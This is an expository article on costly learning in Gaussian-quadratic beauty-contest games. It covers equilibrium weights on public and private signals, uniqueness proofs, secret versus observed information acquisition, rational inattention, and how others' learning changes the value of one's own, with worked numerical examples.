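# Costly learning in Gaussian-quadratic games and the externalities it creates

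## The basic game of matching an unknown state and the average action

Economists use Gaussian-quadratic games to study how much people choose to learn when the best decision depends partly on an unknown fact and partly on what everyone else decides. The games are called Gaussian because the errors in players' signals follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution, and quadratic because a player's losses grow with the square of their mistake. Learning is costly, and what one player learns can affect how well the others do. Economists call this effect an externality when the player ignores it, and much of the literature is about whether externalities lead people to learn too much or too little.

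Consider a large number of firms that sell similar products. Each must set its price before it knows how strong demand will be. Strong demand calls for a high price, but a firm that charges far more than its rivals loses customers, so it also wants to stay near the average price. Each firm first decides how much market research to buy, then uses the results to set its price. *Knowing What Others Know* (Hellwig and Veldkamp, 2008) uses this setting for its model of costly learning, in which a firm's ideal price is a weighted average of demand and the average price.

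*The Qualities of Leadership* (Dewan and Myatt, 2008) applies the same structure outside markets, to party activists. Each activist wants to back the policy that is best for the party but does not know which policy that is. Each also wants to stay close to the party line, which is the average of what all the activists advocate.

### Players, signals and losses

The state θ is the unknown quantity that players want their actions to match. Each player i chooses a number a, and ā is the average of all the choices. The standard model has a continuum of players, which means that no single action moves the average. Players can ignore their own influence on ā, and their individual errors cancel out in it. Dewan and Myatt, whose players are activists, also note that because each activist is negligible and has exactly one best reply, two activists who see the same signals must act alike. Assuming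 that everyone follows the same rule therefore loses no generality.

Players learn about θ from signals, each equal to θ plus a normally distributed error. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, so a better signal has a higher precision. All players see a public signal, and all know that the others see it. Only one player sees a private signal, and its error is independent of the errors in other players' private signals.

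Normal errors make the arithmetic of belief very simple. To combine independent signals, a player averages them with weights proportional to their precisions, and the precision of the result is the sum of the separate precisions. A shared prior belief enters as if it were one more signal. A prior of precision 0.4 and a public signal of precision 0.6, for instance, combine into a common estimate of precision 1. Let z stand for this common estimate and q for its precision. If player i also holds a private signal x of precision t, the player's expectation of the state is

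E[θ] = (q z + t x) / (q + t),

and the variance of the remaining error is 1/(q + t).

In the learning stage, each player chooses the precision t of their signal, at a cost that rises with t. In the acting stage, the signals arrive and players choose their actions simultaneously. In equilibrium, no player could do better by changing their precision or their rule for turning signals into actions while the others keep to theirs. Hellwig and Veldkamp note that the choice of what to learn depends only on variances and covariances, which everyone can work out before any signal arrives. Players can therefore infer how well informed the others are without seeing what information they bought.

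The loss in the acting stage is

(1 − r)(a − θ)² + r(a − ā)².

The coordination weight r sets how much a player cares about the average action relative to the state. When r is positive, actions are complements, so a player wants to choose a higher action when others do, as the price-setting firms do. When r is negative, actions are substitutes, and the second term rewards a player for being far from the average action. The usual example is firms that choose quantities, because higher output by rivals lowers the market price and gives a firm reason to produce less.

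The game restricts r to values below 1 so that the equilibrium is unique. At r = 1, players care only about matching one another, so any action they all share is an equilibrium. When r is above 1 and θ is known, the algebra again gives a single solution, but Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, show that this is only because actions can be any number. If actions are confined to a finite range, however wide, the equilibrium is unique only if r is below 1.

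### Solving the acting stage

A player who has seen the signals chooses a to minimise the expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

2(1 − r)(a − E[θ]) + 2r(a − E[ā]) = 0,

and since the two weights add up to 1, this rearranges to the best reply

a = (1 − r)E[θ] + rE[ā].

If everyone knew θ, averaging this equation over all players would give ā = θ, and every player would choose θ. If players had only the common estimate z, they would all choose z. Between these two cases, E[ā] depends on how other players use signals that player i cannot see.

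The usual method, which Koeppl (2014), in *Public vs. Private Information*, sets out for students, is to guess the form of the answer and then check it. Suppose every other player puts some weight w on the private signal and the rest on the common estimate:

a = w x + (1 − w) z.

Private errors cancel in the average, so ā = wθ + (1 − w)z. Player i knows z but not θ, and therefore expects ā to be wE[θ] + (1 − w)z. Put this into the best reply:

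a = (1 − r + rw)E[θ] + r(1 − w)z.

This is again a weighted average of x and z, so the guess had the right form. What remains is to find the w that reproduces itself. The private signal enters E[θ] with weight t/(q + t), hence

w = (1 − r + rw) · t/(q + t),

and solving for w gives

w = (1 − r)t / (q + (1 − r)t).

If r = 0.5, q = 1 and t = 3, then w = 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. A forecaster who cared only about the state would use the Bayesian weight, 3/4 = 0.75. Suppose the common estimate is 0 and a player's private signal is 10. The player expects the state to be 7.5. Other players put an average weight of 0.6 on their signals, which are centred on the state, so the player expects an average action of 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5. Since r = 0.5, the player chooses the midpoint of 7.5 and 4.5, which is 6. This equals w times the private signal, as the rule requires.

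Coordination changes the player's action but not the player's belief about the state. The player acts as if the private signal had precision (1 − r)t, which here is 1.5 instead of the actual 3.

### Why shared information gets extra weight

The common estimate z is evidence about the state, and it also helps to predict other players' actions because they all see it and act on it. A private signal helps to predict those actions only through what it reveals about the state. A player who wants to be near the others therefore puts more weight on z than its precision alone would justify.

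The effect grows as players respond to one another. Suppose that in the example everyone began as a pure forecaster, with weight 0.75 on the private signal. The best reply is then a weight of about 0.66. Once everybody uses 0.66, the best reply falls to 0.62, then to 0.61, and eventually settles at 0.6. Players judge the quality of the public news correctly throughout, a point that Morris and Shin (2002) emphasize in *Social Value of Public Information* when discussing what they call overreaction.

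They also explain the result through higher-order expectations, which are expectations about other people's expectations. The player with the signal of 10 expects the state to be 7.5, but expects the others' average expectation to be only 0.75 × 7.5, or about 5.6, because they too give the common estimate a quarter of the weight. The player's expectation of what others expect others to expect is about 4.2. Each further step moves closer to z, and the influence of the private signal vanishes in the limit. The equilibrium action is the sum of these expectations, weighted by 1 − r, (1 − r)r, (1 − r)r² and so on. Here that is half of 7.5, plus a quarter of 5.6, plus an eighth of 4.2, and so on, which totals 6. A larger r shifts weight towards the later terms, which depend less on the private signal.

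A single number q can stand for shared information from both the prior and an announcement, because the source makes no difference. *Socially Optimal Coordination* (Angeletos and Pavan, 2006) treats the two separately and finds that coordination scales up the weight on each by the same factor. In the example the factor is 1.6, which raises their combined weight from 0.25 to 0.4.

With substitutes, players instead want to differ from the crowd, so they put less weight on information everyone sees, and w rises above the forecaster's weight. The table keeps q = 1 and t = 3 and varies r. Hellwig and Veldkamp describe r = 0.85 as common in new Keynesian models, a standard family of macroeconomic models in which prices adjust slowly.

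| Coordination weight r | Weight w on the private signal | Variance of actions around the average action | Variance of the average action around the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.82 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

The third column is dispersion, w²/t, which comes from private errors. The fourth is nonfundamental volatility, (1 − w)²/q, which comes from the error in the common estimate, and averaging does not remove it. Angeletos and Pavan prove that, as in the table, a higher r always brings actions closer together and makes the average action vary more around the state.

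### Where the game came from

These games are nicknamed "beauty contests", after a passage in Keynes's *General Theory* of 1936. Keynes described newspaper competitions in which readers picked the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize went to those whose picks were the most popular. A shrewd entrant ignored personal taste and tried to anticipate "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be". Keynes thought professional investors did much the same.

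Morris and Shin turned the parable into the game above, with a continuum of players, one public signal and one private signal each. Their payoff differs a little from the loss given here. It measures a player's distance from each of the other actions and subtracts the population average of that distance, so that what one player gains by being close to the others, another loses. No single player can affect the added terms, so they don't change the best reply. They do strongly affect the group's welfare, and Morris and Shin's best-known claim, that better public information can make everyone worse off, depends on them.

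The best reply predates the paper. Morris and Shin credit Tom Sargent and Preston McAfee with noticing that it also describes the "island economy" of Robert Lucas and Edmund Phelps, an early-1970s model in which producers on separate islands set output without seeing prices elsewhere. Supply on an island rises with the gap between the local price and the expected average price, with slope b. Demand rises with the gap between the expected money supply and the local price, with slope c. Setting supply equal to demand gives a = (1 − r)E[θ] + rE[ā], where a is the local price, ā is the average price, θ is the money supply, and r = b/(b + c).

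Morris and Shin took the precision of private signals as fixed, though they noted in closing that if such signals were costly, players who gave them little weight would have little reason to buy them. Hellwig and Veldkamp added a stage in which players choose what to learn, and asked how one player's choice affects another's.

### Whether there is another equilibrium

Guessing a linear rule and checking it proves that a linear equilibrium exists and that no other linear rule will do. It leaves open whether players might respond to their signals in some curved fashion that everyone else's curved responses make worthwhile. Morris and Shin tried to close off this possibility by substituting the best reply into itself over and over. Write Ē for the average expectation across players, and Ēᵏ for that operation repeated k times. After K substitutions, any equilibrium action must equal

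(1 − r) × the sum of rᵏE[Ēᵏθ] for k from 0 to K, plus rᴷ⁺¹E[Ēᴷā].

As K grows, the sum converges to the linear rule. This completes the proof if the last term goes to zero, which Morris and Shin assumed. Angeletos and Pavan noticed that this needed proof. The power of r shrinks when r is between −1 and 1, but it multiplies an expectation of the average action. Because actions can be any number, the argument did not rule out that expectation growing as fast as the power shrinks. Angeletos and Pavan fixed this by bounding the actions. Hellwig and Veldkamp credit Dewan and Myatt with finding the problem as well, and adapt to their own model an alternative proof from Angeletos and Pavan's *Policy with Dispersed Information* (2007).

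If actions are bounded, an extreme enough normal signal would make the linear rule call for an action outside the bounds. It is enough to require instead that actions have finite variance. The equilibrium rule is then unique for every r below 1, including values of −1 and lower, where the infinite sum does not help. Suppose two different rules both satisfy the best-reply equation. Let d be the difference between the actions they prescribe for a player, and d̄ the average of d over all players. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates the state and leaves d = rE[d̄]. With the common estimate held fixed, we can multiply both sides by d and take expectations. Because the average of d is d̄, the mean square of d must equal r times the mean square of d̄. But the mean square of an average is never larger than that of the things averaged, so when r is below 1, d must be zero.

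Angeletos and Lian (2016), in *Incomplete Information in Macroeconomics*, treat this uniqueness as one of the distinguishing features of beauty contests. In models of bank runs and currency attacks, by contrast, players respond to each other's actions strongly enough to produce several equilibria when everybody knows the state. Uniqueness in beauty contests is guaranteed only when each player's information is already fixed. Hellwig and Veldkamp found that there can be several equilibria when players also choose which signals to observe.

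## Why Gaussian signals and quadratic losses make learning tractable

In most games, it is hard to determine how much information a player should acquire. The player has to consider what they would do after seeing each value the signal could take, how likely each value is, and how the other players, who face the same problem, will act. In the Gaussian-quadratic game, most of this work is unnecessary, and each player's choice of how much to learn reduces to a single number, the private precision t.

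### Losses become variances

Players care about both the state and the average action, but quadratic losses let us merge the two into one target, T = (1 − r)θ + rā. Expanding the squares shows that the loss equals

(a − T)² + r(1 − r)(θ − ā)².

No single action changes ā, so the player cannot affect the second term. The player minimizes the first term on average by setting a equal to the expectation of T given their information, which leaves the conditional variance of T. Information helps the player only by reducing this variance.

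Hellwig, Kohls and Veldkamp (2012), in *Information Choice Technologies*, split it into three parts:

(1 − r)² Var(θ) + 2r(1 − r) Cov(θ, ā) + r² Var(ā).

To compare two sources, a player only needs to know how each changes these three numbers. In the earlier example, where r = 0.5, q = 1 and t = 3, the three numbers are 0.25, 0.15 and 0.09, and the variance of the target is 0.16.

Losses that aren't quadratic require more information. Suppose a firm loses $2 for every dollar it overcharges and $1 for every dollar it undercharges. Its best price is the 33rd percentile of its beliefs about the target, so it needs to know the shape of those beliefs as well as their mean and variance.

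### The value of a signal does not depend on the news

When the others put weight w on their private signals, the target is (1 − r + rw)θ + r(1 − w)z. The player knows z, so the variance of the target is

(1 − r + rw)² / (q + t).

Neither z nor the private signal x appears in this formula. A surprising signal moves the player's estimate further than an unsurprising one but leaves the same uncertainty. In the example, a player with no private signal expects a loss of 0.64 from missing the target, and a player with one expects 0.16, so the signal reduces the expected loss by 0.48 whatever the common estimate is.

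This comes from the normal distribution. Suppose instead demand is either 1 or 0, the chance of 1 is 20%, and a survey gives the right answer 80% of the time. The variance of demand starts at 0.16. After a low result, it falls to about 0.06. After a high result, the two levels are equally likely and the variance rises to 0.25, so the firm is less certain than before the survey. The firm can still calculate the average variance in advance, but the value of a second survey depends on the result of the first.

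If precision costs c per unit, a player in the Gaussian-quadratic game chooses t to minimise the variance plus ct. Each extra unit of precision reduces the variance by less than the one before, so there is a single best choice:

t = (1 − r + rw)/√c − q,

or zero if this is negative. At c = 0.04 the formula gives 0.8/0.2 − 1 = 3, the precision that the example took for granted. If we also substitute the equilibrium value of w, the precision that everyone buys is t = 1/√c − q/(1 − r). We can therefore solve both stages of the game by hand.

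In a yes-or-no decision, by contrast, the value of a signal depends on how likely each outcome already seems. Suppose an employer gains 1 from hiring a good applicant, loses 1 from hiring a bad one and gets 0 from hiring nobody. A test identifies the applicant's type correctly 80% of the time. If the employer initially thinks good and bad are equally likely, the test is worth 0.3. If the chance of a good applicant is 70%, it is worth 0.1. At 90% it is worth nothing, because the employer would hire even an applicant who failed.

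*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) finds the same pattern when the employer can design the test and pays more for a more informative one. In its example, the employer stops testing applicants once the chance that an applicant is good reaches about 90%.

Small amounts of information can also be useless in such decisions. If an applicant has a 70% chance of being good, a test that is right less than 70% of the time never changes the decision, and only a more accurate test has any value. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, give conditions under which each improvement in a signal is worth more than the last, so players buy either the best signal on offer or the worst. With quadratic losses and a constant price per unit of precision, each additional unit is worth less than the last, so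 an intermediate amount can be the best choice.

This convenience makes the model less realistic. Because z drops out of the formula, players learn exactly as much after an alarming announcement as after a reassuring one of the same precision.

### Beliefs about beliefs collapse to a fraction

Each further step in the chain of higher-order expectations shrinks the distance from z by the same fraction, t/(q + t). The weighted sum that gives a player's action is therefore a geometric series, which adds up to

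(1 − r)(q + t) / (q + (1 − r)t).

This is 0.8 in the example. Multiplying it by the player's own fraction, 0.75, gives the familiar weight of 0.6.

Players can differ in how well informed they are, because only the average of their fractions matters. Hellwig and Veldkamp do the same calculation for any number of signals whose errors may be partly shared. A matrix replaces the fraction, and it depends only on the average variances and covariances of what players still don't know.

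The calculation relies on linear rules. If players instead chose the square of their signals, the average action would be θ² + 1/t. The private errors would no longer cancel, and players would need more than the expected value of the state to forecast the average.

### From teams to markets

The linear solution predates the game. In 1962 Roy Radner studied teams whose members share a goal but hold different information that they cannot pool. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* recounts that Radner showed linear rules are optimal if costs are quadratic and all the random variables are normal. John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans later proved that the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly.

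*Decentralized Multicriteria Optimization of Linear Stochastic Systems* (Tamer Başar, 1978) extended the linear result to players with different goals. *Radner's Theorem on Teams and Games with a Continuum of Players* (Ui and Yoshizawa, 2013) shows that the existence of a unique equilibrium in games with a continuum of players already follows from Radner's theorem.

We can see the connection in the basic game. Imagine a team that wants to minimise dispersion plus (1 − r) times nonfundamental volatility. It would choose w to minimise

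w²/t + (1 − r)(1 − w)²/q,

and the answer is the equilibrium weight, w = (1 − r)t/(q + (1 − r)t). Players who each pursue their own interest therefore use their signals as this team would. When r is below 1 the team's problem has only one solution, and so does the game. With the loss used here, the team's objective happens to be the players' own average loss. Other payoffs can lead to the same best replies while giving players quite different interests as a group.

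In the 1980s economists applied the Gaussian-quadratic form to markets with a few firms. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, modelled firms that each receive a private signal about demand and decide how much of it to reveal before choosing output. Lode Li and colleagues in 1987 and Xavier Vives in 1988 let firms buy more precise signals. So many variants followed that Raith (1993), in *A general model of information sharing in oligopoly*, built a single model covering nearly all of those on information sharing.

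Angeletos and Pavan later allowed a much wider range of quadratic payoffs than Morris and Shin's beauty contest, including ones in which other people's actions directly help or harm a player. Vives's large market is a special case of their model.

Quadratic costs and normal noise do not guarantee that the best rules are linear. Başar discusses a counterexample that Hans Witsenhausen published in 1968, in which one decision-maker's action affects what the next one observes, and the best rules are nonlinear. This problem doesn't arise in the basic game because nobody's action changes anyone else's signal.

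### Secret and observed learning

The models of the 1980s usually assumed that firms see how much information their rivals have bought before they choose output. Hauk and Hurkens (1997), in *Secret Information Acquisition in Cournot Markets*, thought this assumption was unrealistic and asked whether it mattered. It matters when there are few firms, and a version of one of their examples shows why.

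Two firms sell the same good and have no production costs. The price is d minus their total output, where d is 72 or 48 with equal probability, and a firm can pay to learn which. If neither firm learns d, each produces 20 and earns 400 on average. If only one learns d, it produces 26 when demand is high and 14 when it is low. It earns 436 on average before paying for the information, while the other firm still averages 400.

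Suppose the second firm also considers learning d. If its rival can see this, the rival expects more competition when demand is high and less when it is low, so it responds less to demand, producing 24 or 16 instead of 26 or 14. Both firms then earn 416 on average, so the second firm gains 16. If the second firm learns in secret, its rival still produces 26 or 14. The second firm's best response is then to produce 23 or 17, which gains it only 9. If the information were priced at 12, the second firm would buy it only if its rival could see it do so.

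Hauk and Hurkens prove that firms choosing their precision on a continuous scale always buy less of it in secret than in the open, unless they buy none in either case. When rivals see that a firm knows more, they respond less strongly to their own signals, which makes their output easier to predict. Each firm would therefore like to announce how well informed it is. But when all of them do, they spend more on research and earn lower profits than if they had all kept quiet.

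With a continuum of players, the difference vanishes. One player's purchase cannot change the average precision or the average action, so the others have no reason to respond to it even if they see it. Hauk and Hurkens show that the difference also fades as a finite market grows, because the many small reactions do not add up to a large one. If demand grows along with the number of firms, n, the extra incentive to learn shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n.

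For small groups, whether learning is secret or observed also affects what theorists can solve. Amir and Lazzati study secret learning, where players can't react to a deviation because they don't see it. They know of no general treatment of observed learning outside models with quadratic payoffs and Gaussian noise.

### When normal signals are the best signals

Normal signals, which we have assumed so far, can also be the best choice for one person with quadratic losses. In models of rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced, people can design any signal but incur a mutual-information cost. This cost is proportional to the expected fall in entropy, which measures how uncertain a belief is. Hellwig and colleagues credit Sims's *Implications of Rational Inattention* (2003) with showing that signals with normal errors are optimal when losses are quadratic. The result also requires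 a normal prior and unbounded actions.

Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal has the highest entropy. A person with quadratic losses cares only about the variance that remains after learning, but the cost of learning depends on how much entropy falls. Reaching a given variance therefore costs least when the person ends up with normal beliefs, which leave entropy as high as possible. If the prior is normal, a signal with normal errors produces such beliefs.

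Let λ be the price of a unit of information. If the prior has precision q, a normal signal of precision t costs (λ/2) ln((q + t)/q). Someone who wants only to match the state minimises this cost plus the remaining variance, 1/(q + t). They learn until the remaining variance is λ/2, and learn nothing if the prior variance is already lower than that.

In the game, if the other players use linear rules and everyone's errors are independent, a player's target is linear in θ and the same reasoning applies. So normal signals are a best reply to normal signals, though there may also be equilibria in which everyone's signals have some other form.

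With other losses, the best signals can be very different. In an example from Maćkowiak and colleagues, a person whose bank charges high overdraft fees has good reason to watch negative balances more closely than positive ones. Matějka and Sims (2011), in *Discrete Actions in Information-Constrained Tracking Problems*, prove that for a broad class of problems the best plan uses only a discrete set of actions, even when the payoffs and the prior are smooth. For instance, a shop might switch between two prices even though it could charge anything in between.

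Sims (2005), in *Rational inattention*, complained that most papers then applying the idea assumed normal uncertainty without the quadratic losses that would justify it. Sims also warned against using the cost measure for every kind of learning. A drug company's chief executive can approve a clinical trial, commission a focus group about packaging or step outside to see if it is raining. If each question has two equally likely answers, all three actions yield one bit of information, but their costs differ greatly.

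Mutual information suits facts that are freely available but take effort to absorb. For market research, a price per customer surveyed is more natural. Precision rises in proportion to the number of customers surveyed, so this price gives the linear cost used above. With that cost, normal errors are again just an assumption.

### Approximating other payoffs

Few real payoffs are quadratic, so economists often use the game as an approximation. They take a smooth payoff u(a, ā, θ) and keep only its first- and second-order terms around the equilibrium that players would reach if they knew the state. The terms that involve the player's own action combine into a squared distance from a target that is linear in θ and ā. The coordination weight r is the cross-derivative of u with respect to a and ā, divided by the absolute value of the second derivative with respect to a. Angeletos and Pavan define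 r this way, and conjecture that the quadratic form is crucial for tractability but not for their results.

The quadratic approximation works well for small mistakes. For example, if a firm loses about 5% of its sales for each 1% it adds to its price, its best price is 25% above unit cost. If its price differs from that by a proportion δ, it earns a fraction (1 + 5δ)/(1 + δ)⁵ of its maximum profit. The quadratic approximation of this fraction is 1 − 10δ².

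| Pricing mistake | Actual loss of profit | Quadratic approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 2% too high | 0.37% | 0.40% |
| 2% too low | 0.43% | 0.40% |
| 20% too high | 20% | 40% |
| 20% too low | 100% | 40% |

The approximation is poor for large mistakes, and it hides the fact that charging too little is far worse than charging too much. Sims saw this as a particular problem for theories of inattention. If people respond slowly to economic news because they give it very little attention, they must remain very uncertain about it, and a local approximation is least reliable when uncertainty is large. The quadratic form also cannot show how learning depends on risk aversion, which was one of the questions Sims wanted to study.

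The normal distribution has no lower limit, so these models also allow negative demand, and a linear rule can give a firm negative output. If average demand is two standard deviations above zero, the chance of negative demand is 2.3%. Modellers usually accept this when such cases are rare. Some of the oligopoly models avoid the problem by assuming only that the expected state is a linear function of the signal. This also holds for some distributions that never fall below zero, and it is enough to make the expected squared error depend only on variances.

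## How other people's learning changes the value of one's own

How much a firm gains from market research can depend on how much its rivals buy, even if it never sees their results, because better-informed rivals respond more closely to demand. Hellwig and Veldkamp's main result, Proposition 1, is that the direction of this effect depends on the sign of r. As other players learn more, extra information becomes more valuable if actions are complements and less valuable if they are substitutes. When r = 0, players have no reason to predict one another, so the value of information does not depend on what the others know.

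### The value of a private signal

A private signal of precision t reduces the variance of a player's target from (1 − r + rw)²/q to (1 − r + rw)²/(q + t), where w is the weight the others put on their own signals. It is worth the difference:

(1 − r + rw)² × (1/q − 1/(q + t)).

The first factor converts uncertainty about the state into uncertainty about the target, and depends on the other players. The second is the amount by which the signal reduces the variance of the state, and depends only on the player's own purchase. The two factors separate because, as Hellwig and colleagues show, a private signal reduces the variance of the state, the variance of the average action and the covariance between them by the same proportion. With q = 1 and t = 3, all three fall to a quarter of their original values.

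As the others' precision rises from zero, their weight w rises from 0 towards 1. The sum 1 − r + rw is always positive, so its square rises with w when r is positive and falls with w when r is negative. This proves the proposition for private signals. The table gives the value of a signal of precision 3 when q = 1.

| Precision the others hold | r = 0.5 | r = 0 | r = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.75 | 3.00 |
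| 1 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Unlimited | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The 0.48 comes from the running example, in which r = 0.5 and everyone has precision 3. The last row is the same for every r because perfectly informed players all choose actions equal to the state, so the average action and everyone's target also equal the state.

### How informed players move the target

Suppose the common estimate is 0 and the state is 1. If the others know only the common estimate, they all choose 0. A player with r = 0.5 should then choose 0.5, halfway between the state and the others' action. If the others hold private signals of precision 3, their average action is 0.6, and the player's target rises to 0.8. The state now affects the target both directly and through the others' actions, so a player who doesn't know the state makes a bigger mistake.

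With r = −1, the target is twice the state minus the average action. If the state rises from 0 to 1, the target rises to 2 when the others know nothing. When they hold precision 3, their average action rises to about 0.86 and the target rises to only 1.14. Their response offsets part of the state's effect on the target, so a player who fails to notice the change loses less.

Hellwig and Veldkamp describe this mechanism as a change in covariance. Informed players make the average action move with the state, and the variance of the target includes the covariance between the two, multiplied by 2r(1 − r), which has the same sign as r. In the running example, the variance of the target for a player who has only the common estimate is 0.25 when nobody is informed. When the others hold precision 3, the covariance term adds 0.30 and the variance of the average action adds 0.09, for a total of 0.64.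 With r = −1, the variance starts at 4. The covariance term then subtracts about 3.4 and the variance of the average action adds about 0.7, for a total of about 1.3. The average action becomes harder to predict in both cases, but with substitutes the reduction from the covariance term is larger than the increase from the variance of the average action.

### Two tempting mistakes

Hellwig and Veldkamp show that players who want to act differently from others gain most from information that nobody else has. A firm choosing its output, for example, wants to produce more when its rivals produce less. Strong demand is a reason to expand, but if rivals also know that demand is strong, they expand too and push the price back down. The firm's best output then changes little between strong and weak demand, so research into demand is worth less to it.

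The firm wants to predict its rivals' average output. In this model, that output depends only on demand and the common estimate, so a signal that predicts it also predicts demand. A signal of higher demand gives the firm a reason to produce more, but it also implies that rivals will produce more, which gives the firm a reason to produce less.

Hellwig and Veldkamp see the same logic in several earlier models. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Sørensen studied winner-take-all forecasting contests, in which a forecaster gains most from being right when the others are wrong, so information loses value as rivals acquire it. It also loses value as more traders acquire it in Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz's model of an asset market, where prices reveal some of what informed traders know.

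Hellwig and Veldkamp stress that when actions are complements, others' learning raises the value of private information as well as shared information, even though the errors in one player's private signal are unrelated to those in anyone else's. The second mistake is to expect this only of shared information, because players who want to coordinate give it extra weight. They give the example of market analysts who each build a research department. The departments' errors are unrelated, but they all study the same market. If the others' forecasts track the market closely, an analyst who wants to stay near them has more reason to study it as well.

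Hellwig and Veldkamp sum up their result by saying that players who want to do what others do "want to know what others know". This is slightly imprecise for private signals, because no player can acquire another's signal, and the result is instead that such players want to know more when others know more.

The proposition in their paper also covers mixtures of private and shared signals, but the strict ranking can fail for these mixtures. Suppose everyone else hears an announcement, and a player with no private signal is deciding whether to listen. The others' private signals are centred on the state, so a player who hears the announcement expects both the state and the average action to equal the common estimate. The value of listening is the variance of that estimate before the announcement, so it is the same whether the others have excellent private signals or none. With a prior of precision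 0.4 and an announcement of precision 0.6, the value is 1.5.

### How much everyone learns

At a constant cost of 0.04 per unit, everyone in the running example buys precision 3. To allow for other costs, let C(t) be the cost of precision t, and C′(t) the cost of a little more. An extra unit of precision reduces the variance of a player's target by

(1 − r + rw)² / (q + t)².

With the equilibrium value of w,

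1 − r + rw = (1 − r)(q + t) / (q + (1 − r)t).

The factor q + t cancels, and the equilibrium condition is

C′(t) = ((1 − r) / (q + (1 − r)t))².

The right-hand side falls as t rises. If the cost is convex, meaning that each unit of precision costs at least as much as the one before, the left-hand side never falls, so the two sides are equal for at most one value of t. If the first unit costs more than ((1 − r)/q)², nobody learns anything.

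Hellwig and Veldkamp rule out the possibility that some players acquire a lot of information and others a little. A player's choice depends on the others only through their average response to the state, which is the same for everybody. All players therefore face the same problem, which has a single solution when the cost of information is convex.

### Why complementarity does not produce several equilibria here

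If learning becomes more attractive when others learn, there may be one equilibrium in which everyone is well informed and another in which nobody learns. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988), which studies this kind of self-reinforcement in models of unemployment, shows that complementarity is necessary but not sufficient for multiple symmetric equilibria. A player's best response must also rise at least one-for-one with the others' choices at some level of those choices.

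In the running example, a player's best choice of precision rises more than one for one with the others' precision, but only when the others know very little. If nobody else has a private signal, the best choice is 1.5, and it rises at first by about 1.25 for each unit of precision the others acquire. The response then weakens quickly. If everyone else chooses 1.5, the best choice is 2.57. If they all choose 2.57, it is 2.91, and repeating this step gives 2.98 and eventually converges to 3. If the others knew the state perfectly, the best choice would be only 4.

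With a constant cost per unit, the slope of the best response at any equilibrium with positive learning is r(1 − w), which is 0.2 here. This slope is always below 1, and a rising marginal cost brings it closer to zero. There is therefore only one equilibrium, because a second would require the best response to rise from below the others' precision to meet it, with a slope of at least 1 where they meet.

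Uniqueness of equilibrium depends on players being able to vary precision continuously, as well as on their signal errors being private. Suppose the only signal players can buy has precision 3 and a fixed price of 0.3. It is worth 0.1875 to a player if nobody else buys it, so the player declines, but 0.48 if everyone else does, so the player buys. Nobody buying and everyone buying are therefore both equilibria. Hellwig and Veldkamp show that there is a range of prices at which both equilibria exist whenever a purchase is all-or-nothing and actions are complements.

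Hellwig and colleagues point out that multiple equilibria can return under a mutual-information cost, because each extra unit of precision then costs less than the last. In the Gaussian game this happens only if r is above 0.5. With r = 0.8, q = 1 and an information price λ of 0.1, for example, there are three equilibria: one in which nobody learns, one with very little learning, and one in which everyone acquires a precision of about 9.5. Shared errors can also produce multiple equilibria, even when signals come in tiny pieces and costs are convex.

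### Does a stronger wish to coordinate reduce learning?

*Information Acquisition and Welfare* (Colombo, Femminis and Pavan, 2014) studies costly learning with a wider range of quadratic payoffs. Szkup's (2012) slides on the paper, which share its title, give its formula for the unique symmetric precision. With the loss used here and a constant cost c per unit, the formula reduces to the familiar t = 1/√c − q/(1 − r), so precision falls as r rises. At a cost of 0.04 per unit and q = 1, players buy 4.5 units of precision when r = −1, 4 when r = 0, 3 when r = 0.5 and none when r = 0.85.

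This is consistent with the result that complementarity makes learning self-reinforcing, because that proposition holds r fixed and varies what the others know. The formula varies r, and in the basic loss a higher r also lowers the weight on the state, so players care less about what they are learning.

Hellwig and Veldkamp scale payoffs differently, dividing the loss by (1 − r)² so that a signal is worth the same at every r to a player whose rivals know nothing. For any single value of r this only changes the units, and a cost of 0.04 in the running example becomes 0.16. But if the cost stays at 0.16 in their units while r varies, equilibrium precision is 1.5/(1 − r), which rises with r instead of falling: it is 0.75 at r = −1, 1.5 at r = 0, 3 at r = 0.5 and 10 at r = 0.85. Whether a stronger wish to coordinate makes people learn less therefore depends on the units in which we hold the cost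 fixed. The sign of the effect of others' learning does not depend on the scaling.

### When complementary actions do not make learning complementary

The link between actions and learning is weaker outside the quadratic game. Szkup and Trevino, in *Information Acquisition in Global Games of Regime Change*, study investors who each decide whether to invest in a risky project. The project succeeds if enough of them invest, and fewer are needed when the economy is stronger. Investing is therefore more attractive when others invest. Before deciding, investors can pay for a more precise signal about the economy.

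A better signal helps an investor here only if it prevents one of two mistakes, investing in a project that fails or staying out of one that succeeds. The investor does not need to match anything closely. The precision of other people's signals matters only because it changes how strong the economy must be for the project to succeed. Information becomes more valuable if that change makes both mistakes a real danger, and less valuable if it leaves the investor worried mainly about one of them.

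Szkup and Trevino find that learning is always complementary if the cost of investing is exactly half the return on a successful project. At other costs, it may not be complementary when prior expectations about the economy fall in a middle range. In one such case, investing is expensive, expectations are fairly good, and a poorly informed investor faces well-informed ones. The investor already fears backing a failure more than missing a success. If the others learn still more, success requires a stronger economy, which widens the gap between these fears and reduces the investor's gain from a better signal.

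Szkup and Trevino attribute the contrast to a difference in what makes information valuable. In the quadratic game, its value depends on the covariance between signals and the state, whereas in their game it depends on the probability that a signal falls on the wrong side of a cutoff.

### Interdependence is not yet an externality

Others' learning changes the value of a player's own, but whether it helps or harms the player is a separate question. Cooper and John use "spillover" for the effect of one player's choice on another's payoff (the externality) and "strategic complementarity" for an effect on another's best choice. Colombo and colleagues likewise attribute any gap between equilibrium and efficient learning to externalities, which they treat separately from whether actions are complements or substitutes.

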